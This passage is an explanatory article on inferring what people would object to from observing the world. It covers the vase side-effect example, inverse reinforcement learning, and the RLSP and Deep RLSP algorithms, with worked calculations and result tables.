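# Learning What People Would Object To by Observing the World

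## Why objections go unstated, and what a watching machine could learn

Artificial intelligence research on learning preferences by passive observation aims to build machines that infer what people want, and what they would object to, from existing evidence such as the condition of a room, the way people usually arrange their belongings, and recordings of people at work. Nobody answers the machine's questions, rates its conduct or tells it what these preferences are. Machines need to learn this way because the instructions people give leave out nearly all of their preferences.

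The standard example involves a vase. In the version in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs straight over a vase. The robot's objective rewards only being at the door, so it takes the shortest path and breaks the vase. *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account by Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), explains that the robot's model of the room correctly predicts the breakage. But the robot has no reason to count the breakage as bad, because Alice forgot to mention vases. The broken vase is an objectionable state, which means one that the people affected would rather the robot had avoided, whether or not they said so beforehand.

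### Why people leave these things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the vase to AI safety research as an example of a negative side effect. A side effect is a change an agent causes while pursuing a goal that neither requires nor rules out that change. In the paper's example, a robot moves a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water. A designer who anticipates this can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there are many other possible side effects, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test worlds, includes a version of this problem. The agent is rewarded for reaching a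 goal, but a box is in the way. The short route pushes the box to a place from which the agent cannot move it back, while a longer route leaves it where the agent still can. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up.

Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that this resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 in work on logic-based AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, a program can deduce from these rules that the object is in the garden. It cannot deduce that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a rule for each property that each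 action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that means almost M × N rules, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. Logicians eventually found workable ways to state one default instead, that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, which more or less solved the technical problem. Philosophers still disagree about a wider question, how a reasoner could pick out what is relevant without first going through everything that is not.

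Shah and colleagues apply the analogy to rewards: designers specify the task but forget the frame, which is everything that should stay as it is. The analogy is good, but the logicians' solution doesn't carry over. They could sensibly assume that facts stay unchanged unless stated otherwise, because most actions leave most things alone. It is much less reliable to assume that people want everything left unchanged unless they say otherwise. Shah and Krasheninnikov observe that a robot told to fetch coffee, and penalized for every change it makes, might go out and buy a cup of coffee because making one would affect the water and the coffee machine.

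Lawyers and economists are familiar with the same gap in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, yet neither party means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. Contracts have such gaps because nobody can think of every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously. People who write reward functions face the same problems, and the paper concludes that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

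They also consider a human box-mover whose contract has no clause about vases. She walks around the vase anyway because she knows the contract has an implied term, supplied by courts, employers, her reputation and her own sense of shame. But she might rightly knock the vase over if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed and nobody cared about the vase. If the patients held the vase sacred, the answer could change again. The objection therefore depends on the circumstances, which is a problem for any method that tries to learn it by looking at vases.

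People also forget to ask for what they already have, because they are used to it. Shah and Krasheninnikov ask the reader to imagine what could go wrong with a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and has an incentive to be quick. In their list, which they call incomplete, the robot could track dirt onto pristine furniture, topple a cabinet of wine bottles, keep serving through a power cut, or split dishes into smaller ones so that it has more to serve.

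Software agents face the same difficulty with ordinary requests. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 simulated tasks such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where the user plainly does not mean active projects or files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong in daily use, and stronger models have appeared since. The test is relevant here mainly because the agent could have discovered the requirement in each scenario by exploring its surroundings.

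### States, policies and rewards in Alice's room

A state is a complete description of Alice's room at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The dynamics are how the room changes after each action, or when nobody acts. For example, the vase breaks if the robot steps on it, no later action can mend it, and dust settles on its own. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each state, possibly by assigning probabilities to actions. One example is "take the shortest path to the purple door".

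Features are measured properties of a state. Shah and colleagues use the number of broken vases, whether the robot stands on a carpet, and which door it has reached. A reward function gives each state a number, higher for states that are wanted more, and in the simplest case it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Here each *f* is a feature of the state *s* and each *θ* is its weight. Alice's request amounts to a reward with a positive weight on the purple door and zero weight on broken vases, but her real preferences put a negative weight on broken vases. A designer who never thought about vases would write the same zero as one who doesn't care about them, so the robot needs other evidence to tell which one it is working for.

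### From behaviour back to wishes

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. People's behaviour seldom is, so much later work assumes instead that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For a choice *c* from a set of options *C*,

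$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and when *β* is large she almost always picks the best one.

As an invented example, suppose Alice herself crosses the room, walking around the vase takes two points of effort, and *β* is 1. If she does not care about the vase, the formula gives a 12% chance that she walks around it. If breaking it would be as bad for her as five points of effort, the chance is 95%. One observed detour is therefore about eight times as likely if she cares. Because a broken vase stays broken, a vase that is still whole after five crossings means she took the detour every time. The chance of that is about one in 40,000 if she does not care and 78% if she does. A robot that never saw her walk could still infer from the whole vase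 that she cares about it, provided it knew that she had crossed the room five times and that her path led past the vase.

It would also need the right model of Alice. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a small grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person is short-sighted and considers only the bottom one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality must conclude that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better, although the person never compared them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses such mismatches between the assumed model and real behaviour mathematically, and suggests that very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

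The same formula extends to evidence that hardly looks like a choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating many kinds of human behaviour, and the traces it leaves behind, as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, often one that nobody wrote down. They do not expect the scheme to fit every kind of feedback. The robot needs the set of options and a "grounding" that links each option to a course of behaviour whose reward it can evaluate. When a person switches a robot off, the other option was to let it carry on. When a robot finds a room in a certain state, the options are all the states the room could have been in, and each is linked to the histories of human action that would have ended there. If shoes are lined up at an entrance, somebody put them that way. A pristine carpet on a convenient route suggests that people have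 taken care to walk elsewhere. One weakness, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot has to guess the set of options and may guess wrong. If somebody laid the carpet this morning, its clean surface is little evidence that people avoid walking on it.

### What a snapshot, a set of scenes and a video each leave out

A snapshot is one observed state with no record of how it came about. Shah and colleagues' algorithm learns from a snapshot by simulating the pasts that could have produced it, so it depends on knowing the dynamics. Without them, a robot could not tell that keeping a vase whole takes care but letting it gather dust does not. Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the robot cannot learn from a snapshot about dangers that never arose. In one of their test rooms, the vase stands far from any path Alice would sensibly have taken from her known starting point.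 The intact vase is therefore no evidence that she cares about it, so the algorithm gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks over the vase on its way to a different goal.

Many arranged scenes, say a thousand kitchens, make up for some of this. One kitchen with the knives in a high drawer could be chance, while several hundred suggest a reason. However, the scenes do not show what people did or what they gave up to do it, so a machine cannot tell whether people chose an arrangement or merely put up with it. The scenes also contain few disasters, because people sweep up broken glass. A machine that learns what is usual from them will find both broken vases and grand pianos rare, and it cannot tell from rarity alone which of the two people would mind.

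Video of people acting shows the order of events and the effort involved, such as a detour around a vase or a hand shooting out to steady it. It cannot show which alternatives a person had in mind, or whether she avoided something out of care or because she had no reason to go near it. People who are good at a task also rarely come close to its worst outcomes, so the footage may be least informative about the states a clumsy robot is most likely to reach.

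### Wanting something and objecting to something

All three kinds of evidence bear on both what people want and what they would object to, which are not simply opposites. A basket of apples beside an apple tree is a sign that Alice wants apples picked, but an empty basket would not upset her. She would object if the robot smashed a neighbour's ugly vase, though she never wanted that vase.

Asking people what they want works fairly well. They want only a few things at any one time, and each involves changing something about the world as it is now, so they have these wants in mind. Asking Alice what she would object to is harder, because the list is endless and most of the things on it have never crossed her mind, since they have never happened in her house. Showing her possible outcomes and asking whether she objects helps only with the outcomes that somebody thought to show.

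Observation may work best for the preferences that asking tends to miss. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the environment is already fairly good by people's own standards, so a random change is more likely to spoil it than improve it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues from a theoretical analysis that an observed state is especially well suited to showing what a robot should leave unchanged, which is the part of the reward people tend to forget. He calls the drawback a status quo bias. The inferred reward favours the state the robot found so strongly that a robot following it alone would hardly do anything. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest dividing the inferred reward into a task part ("go to the black door") and a frame part ("don't break the vase"). They expect many people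 to largely share the frame part, in which case a robot could take its task from the person giving orders and its frame from everybody. They left this as future work.

Researchers disagree about which evidence to rely on, and whether any of it is enough. Some would infer people's wishes from the state of the world, because people have already shaped it to suit themselves. Others would rather watch people act, because a recording shows effort and sequence that can't be seen in a tidy room. A third approach is to learn from many arranged scenes what a normal, acceptable arrangement looks like, and to treat departures from it with suspicion. Advocates of impact penalties would have the agent limit every change it makes, welcome or unwelcome, without inferring wishes at all. Sceptics hold that no amount of observation can establish what people want without assumptions about how their wants lead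 to actions.

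## Inferring wishes from a single observed state

A household robot starts work in a home that people have lived in for years and arranged to suit themselves, so the state of the home is evidence of what they want. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that works from a single snapshot. They hope to use it to correct badly specified instructions rather than replace instructions altogether.

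### Why an ordinary room is evidence

In the plain-language article *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) imagine a visitor who walks into a room, finds an elaborate house of cards, and immediately takes more care. Their explanation is that the visitor can see how much effort somebody put into it, and nobody would go to that trouble for something they cared nothing about. Past experience can't explain the visitor's care, because the visitor has presumably never seen such a thing before, and neither can evolution, because our ancestors did not come across giant houses of cards. A footnote adds that some visitors might want to knock the cards down, but even they know that doing so counts as destruction.

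The argument also covers things that nobody built. Shah and Krasheninnikov apply it to a clean floor. If the occupants wanted a dirty floor, they would have dirtied it, and if they didn't care, somebody would eventually have walked across it in dirty shoes. They conclude that the only remaining explanation is that the occupants want the floor clean. This is too strong, since the occupants may have moved in yesterday, but other explanations become less likely with each week the floor stays clean.

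This would also explain why doing nothing is often a sensible default for a robot. A robot that knew the reason could work out when to act instead.

The evidence also takes nobody any time to provide. A common alternative is to have people compare pairs of video clips of a machine's behaviour. According to Lindner and Shah, teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward this way takes 750 comparisons.

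### From a snapshot to its possible pasts

In principle, the robot could infer Alice's wishes by listing every reward function she might have, simulating what she would do under each, and keeping those that could have led to the room as the robot found it. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe this as a completely intractable algorithm that should still do well. Keeping a vase intact in a busy passage takes effort, so only a small share of the possible reward functions would lead Alice to do it, and those favour intact vases. Dust gathers on the vase without any effort, so it appears under most reward functions and is no evidence that Alice likes dust.

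Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, makes this practical in very small worlds. The robot starts work at time 0, in state *s*₀. It assumes that Alice has already been acting for *T* steps, starting from state *s*₋ₜ at time −*T*. It knows the dynamics and the features, and must find the weights *θ* that Alice puts on those features.

First it needs a model of how Alice behaves. RLSP takes this from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. At every step Alice is Boltzmann-rational, and she compares her actions by their long-run value *Q*, which is the reward of the present state plus the value of whatever is likely to follow:

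$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

The dynamics *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. *V* is a softened maximum, close to the value of the best action when one action is clearly best. The computer calculates these quantities backwards from the last step.

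For any given weights, the model assigns a probability to each complete past. The robot saw none of these pasts, only the state at the end, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This sum is the likelihood of the observed state. RLSP searches for the weights that make it large.

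### One vase and four routes

In an invented example of what the sum does, four equally long routes lead to Alice's door, and three of them cross the vase. Each action in this room has only one possible outcome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the step-by-step model then reduces to a simpler one over whole routes, where a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

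If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she takes each route with probability one quarter, so the vase survives with probability 0.25. Now suppose that breaking it costs her 3 units, charged once. (In RLSP itself the reward accrues at every step, so a broken vase would go on costing her.) The chance that the vase survives is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-3}} \approx 0.87$$

If she would gain 3 units by breaking it, the same formula with the sign reversed gives less than 2%.

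This calculation ignores the possibility that she wants the vase broken, and the robot begins with even odds on whether she cares about it. After one crossing, an intact vase raises its belief that she cares to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.25), or 0.78. After three crossings, if she chooses her route independently each time, an intact vase is about 42 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, and the belief rises to 0.98. If none of the routes passes the vase, it always survives whatever she wants, so the belief stays at 0.5.

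Avoiding the vase takes Alice no extra effort here, because all the routes are equally long. The intact vase is evidence of her wishes only because most of the ways she could have crossed the room would have broken it. The variant that Jeon and colleagues propose treats the final state as the thing chosen, and it ignores how many pasts lead to each state because it averages their rewards, whereas RLSP adds up their probabilities. With two possible final states, vase whole and vase broken, an indifferent Alice leaves the vase whole half the time under this variant, instead of a quarter of the time. One crossing then raises the belief to only 0.66.

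### Climbing towards the best weights

With a single weight to find, a computer could try every plausible value. With many, RLSP starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. That direction is the gradient, and Shah and colleagues show that it has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

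Here *τ* is one possible past, and the last term is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the robot had watched that past happen. RLSP in effect averages this gradient over every past that fits the room, weighting each past by its probability given the room and the current guess.

The IRL gradient for a single past is a sum over its steps. Each step contributes

$$g(s_t, a_t) = f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big] - F_t(s_t)$$

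where *F* is the total of each feature that Alice could expect to accumulate from a given state until the end. The first two terms are what she can expect after the action she took, and the last is what she could expect before choosing. So *g* measures how much more of each feature her action leads to than her average action would. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, the technical paper behind the article of the same name, describe the overall effect as a movement towards what the person must have done and away from what she would do if the current guess were right.

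In the four-route room, the weight on broken vases starts at zero. The average route then breaks 0.75 of a vase, while the only route that fits the observed room breaks none, so the gradient is −0.75 and the weight falls. At a weight of −3, the average has dropped to 0.13 and the gradient is −0.13. The gradient never reaches zero, because the more Alice values the vase, the better her preferences explain why it is whole. To stop the weight from falling forever, Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes very large weights implausible before the robot observes anything. If the curve is centred at zero, the weight in this example settles at about −0.62 with a standard deviation of 1 and about −1.55 with a standard deviation of 2. The snapshot therefore shows that broken vases are bad, but how bad depends heavily on the prior the designer chose.

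Listing the pasts one by one would take far too long. With five possible actions and ten steps there are almost ten million sequences of actions. Dynamic programming avoids the list by grouping together all the pasts that pass through the same state at the same time. A backward sweep first computes Alice's policy and the expected features *F* for every state and time. A forward sweep then computes the probability *p* of reaching each state, along with a running total *G* of the gradients of all the pasts that reach it, each multiplied by its probability:

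$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big[\, p_t(s)\, g(s,a) + G_t(s) \,\big]$$

*G* starts at zero. At the end, the gradient is *G*₀(*s*₀) divided by *p*(*s*₀). The result is exact, and the work grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. But both sweeps have to cover every state. Ten objects that can each be in ten places make ten billion states, which is why the 2019 experiments use small grids and why Lindner and colleagues later switched to sampling likely pasts.

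### Adding the instruction back

Because of its status quo bias, the inferred reward cannot guide the robot alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, this reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even if she has just asked it to. The experiments therefore add the two sets of weights together:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

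Here *θ*_spec represents the instruction and *λ* sets how much weight it gets. If *λ* is too small, the robot stays where it is, and if it is too large, the robot breaks the vase. Shah and colleagues tuned *λ* for RLSP and the trade-off for the methods they compared it with. In a real house, nobody would know Alice's true reward, so *λ* could not be tuned against it.

They also tried a method that looks more principled, in which the robot's prior, before seeing the room, is that Alice's reward is probably close to what she asked for. They point out that this assumption is predictably wrong, because Alice gives instructions when she wants something to change, whereas the reward that explains the room mostly favours keeping it as it is. In their tests the two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that simple addition is slightly more robust. Addition also works when the instruction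 and the inferred reward use different features.

### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, one of them in two versions. Each has a true reward, an instruction that leaves part of it out, a starting state for Alice, and a later starting state for the robot. In the main comparison the robot knows where Alice started. The score is the robot's expected true reward as a share of the most that any policy could expect.

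The comparison includes three other robots. The first only follows the instruction. The second also receives a penalty for any change from the features it first observed. The third uses relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| | Vase in the room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
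| Instruction only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Penalty on deviation | succeeds | fails | fails | only if the penalty is small | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | only if the penalty is small | fails | succeeds |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

These results date from 2019. Shah and colleagues designed the test worlds, which they call proof-of-concept environments, to show the properties of their own method. The table is therefore better evidence of the kinds of cases where each method works than of how often those cases arise in real homes.

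In the ordinary vase room, only the first robot behaves differently from the rest. The toy train is a more revealing test. It runs around a track by itself and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks it immediately, because the feature that records the train's position stops changing once the train is broken. RLSP puts a negative weight on broken trains and no weight on any particular position. The train moves without Alice's help, so the state of the room can be explained without assuming she cares where the train is.

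In the apple world, the robot is given no instruction. There are three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers from this a positive weight on apples in baskets, so the robot starts picking apples. The two penalty robots leave the apples where they are, since a penalty gives a robot no reason to start a task. Shah and colleagues are not sure this success is desirable, because a robot that infers tasks might do one of them instead of the task Alice sets.

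The battery world bears most directly on the choice between inferring wishes and limiting change. The train, now unbreakable, stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. Alice started with two, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. In the easy version, the instruction covers both the train and the purple door. In the hard version, it covers only the door, so a robot that follows it lets the train stop.

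RLSP solves both versions. It infers that Alice wants the train to run, because her actions would then have led to the missing battery and the moving train. The robot picks up the last battery and stays at the purple door except when it delivers the battery to the train. Neither penalty robot can solve the hard version. Their objectives penalize using up a battery because it is an irreversible change, and nothing in the instruction outweighs that penalty. Alice wants this side effect, but a method with no information about her wishes cannot distinguish it from breaking a vase.

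The inferred reward is partly wrong, though. RLSP also puts a negative weight on batteries, as if Alice disliked having them. She would use up batteries whether she wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of the batteries by putting them in the train, so a single snapshot barely distinguishes the two motives. In this world the error is harmless because both motives lead to the same action. In a house with no train, the same weight could lead a robot to throw away spare batteries. The apple world produced similar errors, with a negative weight on apples still on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple.

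### The far-away vase

RLSP's one failure in the table is the far-away vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken it only by making a very long detour, and such detours contribute almost nothing to the likelihood. The pasts that fit the room contain no broken vases, and neither does the behaviour the model expects of an indifferent Alice. The gradient is the difference between the two, which is close to zero, so the weight on broken vases stays near zero, where the prior put it, and the robot breaks the vase.

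The robot correctly infers that Alice's behaviour is no evidence about this vase, but then mistakenly plans as though she does not mind what happens to it. RLSP returns a single best estimate for each weight, so the robot cannot distinguish an unknown weight from one known to be zero. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe a sampling algorithm that estimates the whole range of plausible weights. With that range, a robot could detect that the weight on vases is unknown and avoid them as a precaution. In early trials the sampler was slower and noisier than RLSP, and Shah and colleagues did not test it further.

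In most real cases the robot would not know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues ran the tests again with every starting state equally likely. With this change, the robot does walk around the vase. Some of the possible pasts now begin at the purple door, from which the shortest route to the black door runs over the vase. If Alice had started there and did not care about the vase, she would have broken it, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares.

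The four-route example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to have started where three of the four routes cross the vase or where none do. The vase then has a 0.63 probability of being intact if she is indifferent and 0.94 if she cares, so seeing it intact after one trip raises the robot's belief that she cares from 0.5 to 0.60. That belief would rise to 0.78 if the robot knew she had started where three routes cross the vase, and stay at 0.5 if it knew she had started where none do. Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in the ordinary vase room, where uncertainty about the starting point made the negative weight on broken vases smaller.

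They describe the benefit of an unknown start as protection against overfitting, or reading too much into a few possible pasts. Results from the ordinary vase room support this. With a known start, RLSP wrongly gave standing on carpets a small positive weight, because the few routes that fitted the room usually crossed a carpet. With an unknown start, it considered many more routes and the weight fell to about zero.

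In the far-away room, however, Alice really did start in the bottom left corner and never had to avoid the vase. The robot reaches the right answer by assuming she took care that she may never have taken, and it would have been just as protective of a fragile object she did not care about. This is a good error to make, because it usually leads to nothing worse than a longer walk. But the robot is cautious only because it does not know where Alice had been, and the caution would disappear if it found out.

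### How long has Alice been at work?

RLSP also needs a value for *T*, the number of steps Alice took before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed value while keeping her starting point unknown. If the starting point is known and *T* is wrong, there is often no sequence of *T* steps that leads from that starting point to the observed room.

If the assumed *T* is too short, performance gets worse. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so the robot remains unsure what Alice was trying to achieve.

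If the robot assumes Alice had more time than she did, it still correctly infers what to avoid, but its inferences about tasks get worse. A vase that has survived for longer seems more valuable. Similarly, three crossings in the worked example raise the belief to 0.98, while one raises it to 0.78. But if the robot assumes Alice had 100 steps and she picked only two apples, it infers that she didn't want apples much, because she could have collected many more. In the battery world, the train is running on a battery that must have been put in two steps earlier, so under the same assumption Alice must have waited until the 98th step to do it. Hardly any reward function would explain that, so performance falls.

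Even then, Shah and colleagues found that the robot did about as well as one that simply followed the instruction, so in these tests a wrong *T* removed the benefit of RLSP but did no further harm. They warn that this may be true only in gridworlds. Real people make long plans with many stages, and the robot may arrive in the middle of one, for example while Alice is packing to move house.

### What the robot has to know beforehand

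A single state by itself would be too little evidence to support all these conclusions. Most of the information comes from the dynamics and the features, which the robot has before it looks at the room.

All the evidence about Alice's wishes comes from comparing the observed room with how it would look if she did not care, which depends on the dynamics. If the robot in the four-route example believes that the vase is rubber and survives being stepped on, it expects the vase to be whole whichever route Alice took, so its belief that she cares about the vase stays at 0.5. If the vase stands in a corner but the robot wrongly thinks that three of the routes cross it, that belief rises to 0.78 without justification. RLSP also uses the dynamics to infer that the train moves without Alice, while apples do not get into baskets on their own.

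Nobody can learn dynamics from one state, as Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge. They suggest that a robot could learn them while it acts and revise its account of the past as its model improves. This seems reasonable to expect of a capable robot, since it can find out whether vases break without knowing whether anyone minds. But a robot that learns by acting which things are fragile may break some of them before it can infer that it shouldn't.

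Features connect the observed state to other states. Ten ornaments, each either whole or broken, have 1,024 possible states. With one feature per ornament, the robot has ten weights to find, and each weight applies to every state in which its ornament is broken. Without features, it would have to find 1,024 separate values after observing one state.

If a neural network has to learn the features and the reward together from RLSP's gradient, Lindner and colleagues expect it to collapse to a useless reward. That reward gives a very high value to the exact state the robot found, down to the angle of each chair, and nothing to any other state. It has a higher likelihood than "Alice dislikes broken vases" because it makes the observed state almost certain, while the rule about vases leaves open where the chairs will be. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the features separately and keep the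 reward as a weighted sum of them. A robot with the collapsed reward would treat a moved teacup and a smashed vase as equally bad. In practice it would penalize every change, including the ones Alice wants, which is the behaviour RLSP was meant to improve on.

The reliance on features also limits how much of the original problem RLSP solves. Alice's robot could protect the vase because somebody had included "number of broken vases" in its list of features. If the designer had never thought of vases, that feature would have been missing and the robot would have walked over the vase as before. RLSP still makes the designer's job easier, because listing the things that might matter is easier than deciding how much each one matters. A long list does little harm, since a feature that explains nothing about the room tends to get a weight near zero. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions of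 known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic and say they made them to show what the idea could do.

More recent work tries to learn the features from people. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a crowded table, the push does not show which object mattered, or whether the problem was the cup itself or the water in it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses this with FERRET, a method that lets the person rearrange the objects instead and learns the relevant features from that change. This is deliberate correction rather than passive observation, because the person changes the scene to teach the robot, whereas Alice kept her vase whole with no robot in mind.

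## Reconstructing the past in larger settings, by machines and by people

A real house has too many possible states for RLSP to cover, so a robot there would have to consider a few likely pasts and ignore the rest. People seem to do this easily when they find an open drawer or a trail of crumbs, and psychologists have measured how closely a calculation like RLSP's predicts what people conclude.

### Simulating backwards from the present

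Lindner and colleagues adapted RLSP to simulated robots whose joints can take any angle and speed, so that there is no finite list of states to work through. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples pasts in reverse. To simulate a future, a computer picks an action, works out the next state, and repeats. Deep RLSP starts from the observed state *s*₀, guesses which action led to it, guesses which state came before that action, and repeats:

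$$p(\text{past} \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1})\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The term *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁), the inverse policy, gives the likely last action of someone who is now in state *s*ₜ₊₁. The other term, the inverse dynamics, gives the state in which they probably took that action.

Neural networks learn both the inverse policy and the inverse dynamics from examples. The computer works out how Alice would act if the current guess about her reward were right, and simulates this behavior many times. It then trains the inverse policy to predict each action from the state that followed it. The inverse policy returns a distribution over possible actions, because different actions can lead to the same state. The inverse dynamics network learns from 1,000 runs of random movement.

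To update the weights, Deep RLSP simulates *T* steps backwards from the observed state. From the earliest state it reaches, it simulates *T* steps forwards again, this time with Alice acting on the current guess. It adds up the features along both paths and moves the weights by the difference:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)\Big]$$

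Suppose the robot finds a whole vase but currently believes that Alice wants it broken. A broken vase cannot mend itself, so the vase is whole throughout a backward simulation of ten steps, and the total for broken vases is 0. In the forward simulation, Alice breaks the vase on, say, her fourth step, so it is broken in the remaining seven states and the total is 7. The difference is 0 − 7 = −7, so the weight on broken vases falls. The simulations differ because only the backward one has to fit the observed room.

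Deep RLSP also learns its features, using a network that encodes each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. A designer no longer has to list what might matter. But the network learns to encode whatever varies when the robot moves at random, which may not be what people care about. Lindner and colleagues kept the hand-written features when they ran Deep RLSP in the five small worlds from the RLSP tests. The purple door is only a location in the grid, and the network would have no reason to single it out.

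Deep RLSP also makes no use of Alice's starting point, which RLSP did use, because its inverse networks learn from many kinds of movement, not only from runs that begin where she began. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. An observer who knows that she set out from Tokyo should imagine a different flight than if she had set out from New York. In return, *T* no longer has to match the time she has been at work. Lindner and colleagues start it at 1 and raise it to 10. Results were worse at 30, probably because small errors in the inverse dynamics build up with every step.

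Ten steps is about half a second of a simulated robot's running. With such a short reconstruction and no starting point, Deep RLSP has little way to tell whether a vase has survived many crossings or just one.

The robot also still needs an accurate simulator for the forward half of the calculation. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour did not carry over to the actual environment.

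### What the simulated robots learned

The main tests, which involved no people, used three bodies in a physics simulator: a pendulum balanced on a cart, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, took states from its runs, and gave Deep RLSP those states without the reward.

They compared it with a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which ignores history and rewards the robot for reaching states that resemble the observed one. They also ran GAIL, an established imitation method, which also received the action and the next state. Each score below is an average over three runs, each using a single observed state (for GAIL, a single step).

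| | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, balancing | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

AverageFeatures beats the full method on every task except the pendulum, and it scores more than twice as much on running backwards. The pendulum result is also less reliable than it looks. The mean over three runs is 303, with a standard error of 299. Since scores cannot fall below zero, one run must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. The training data for this task also had to include runs by an expert policy that could already balance the pendulum, because a pendulum that moves at random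 falls over almost immediately.

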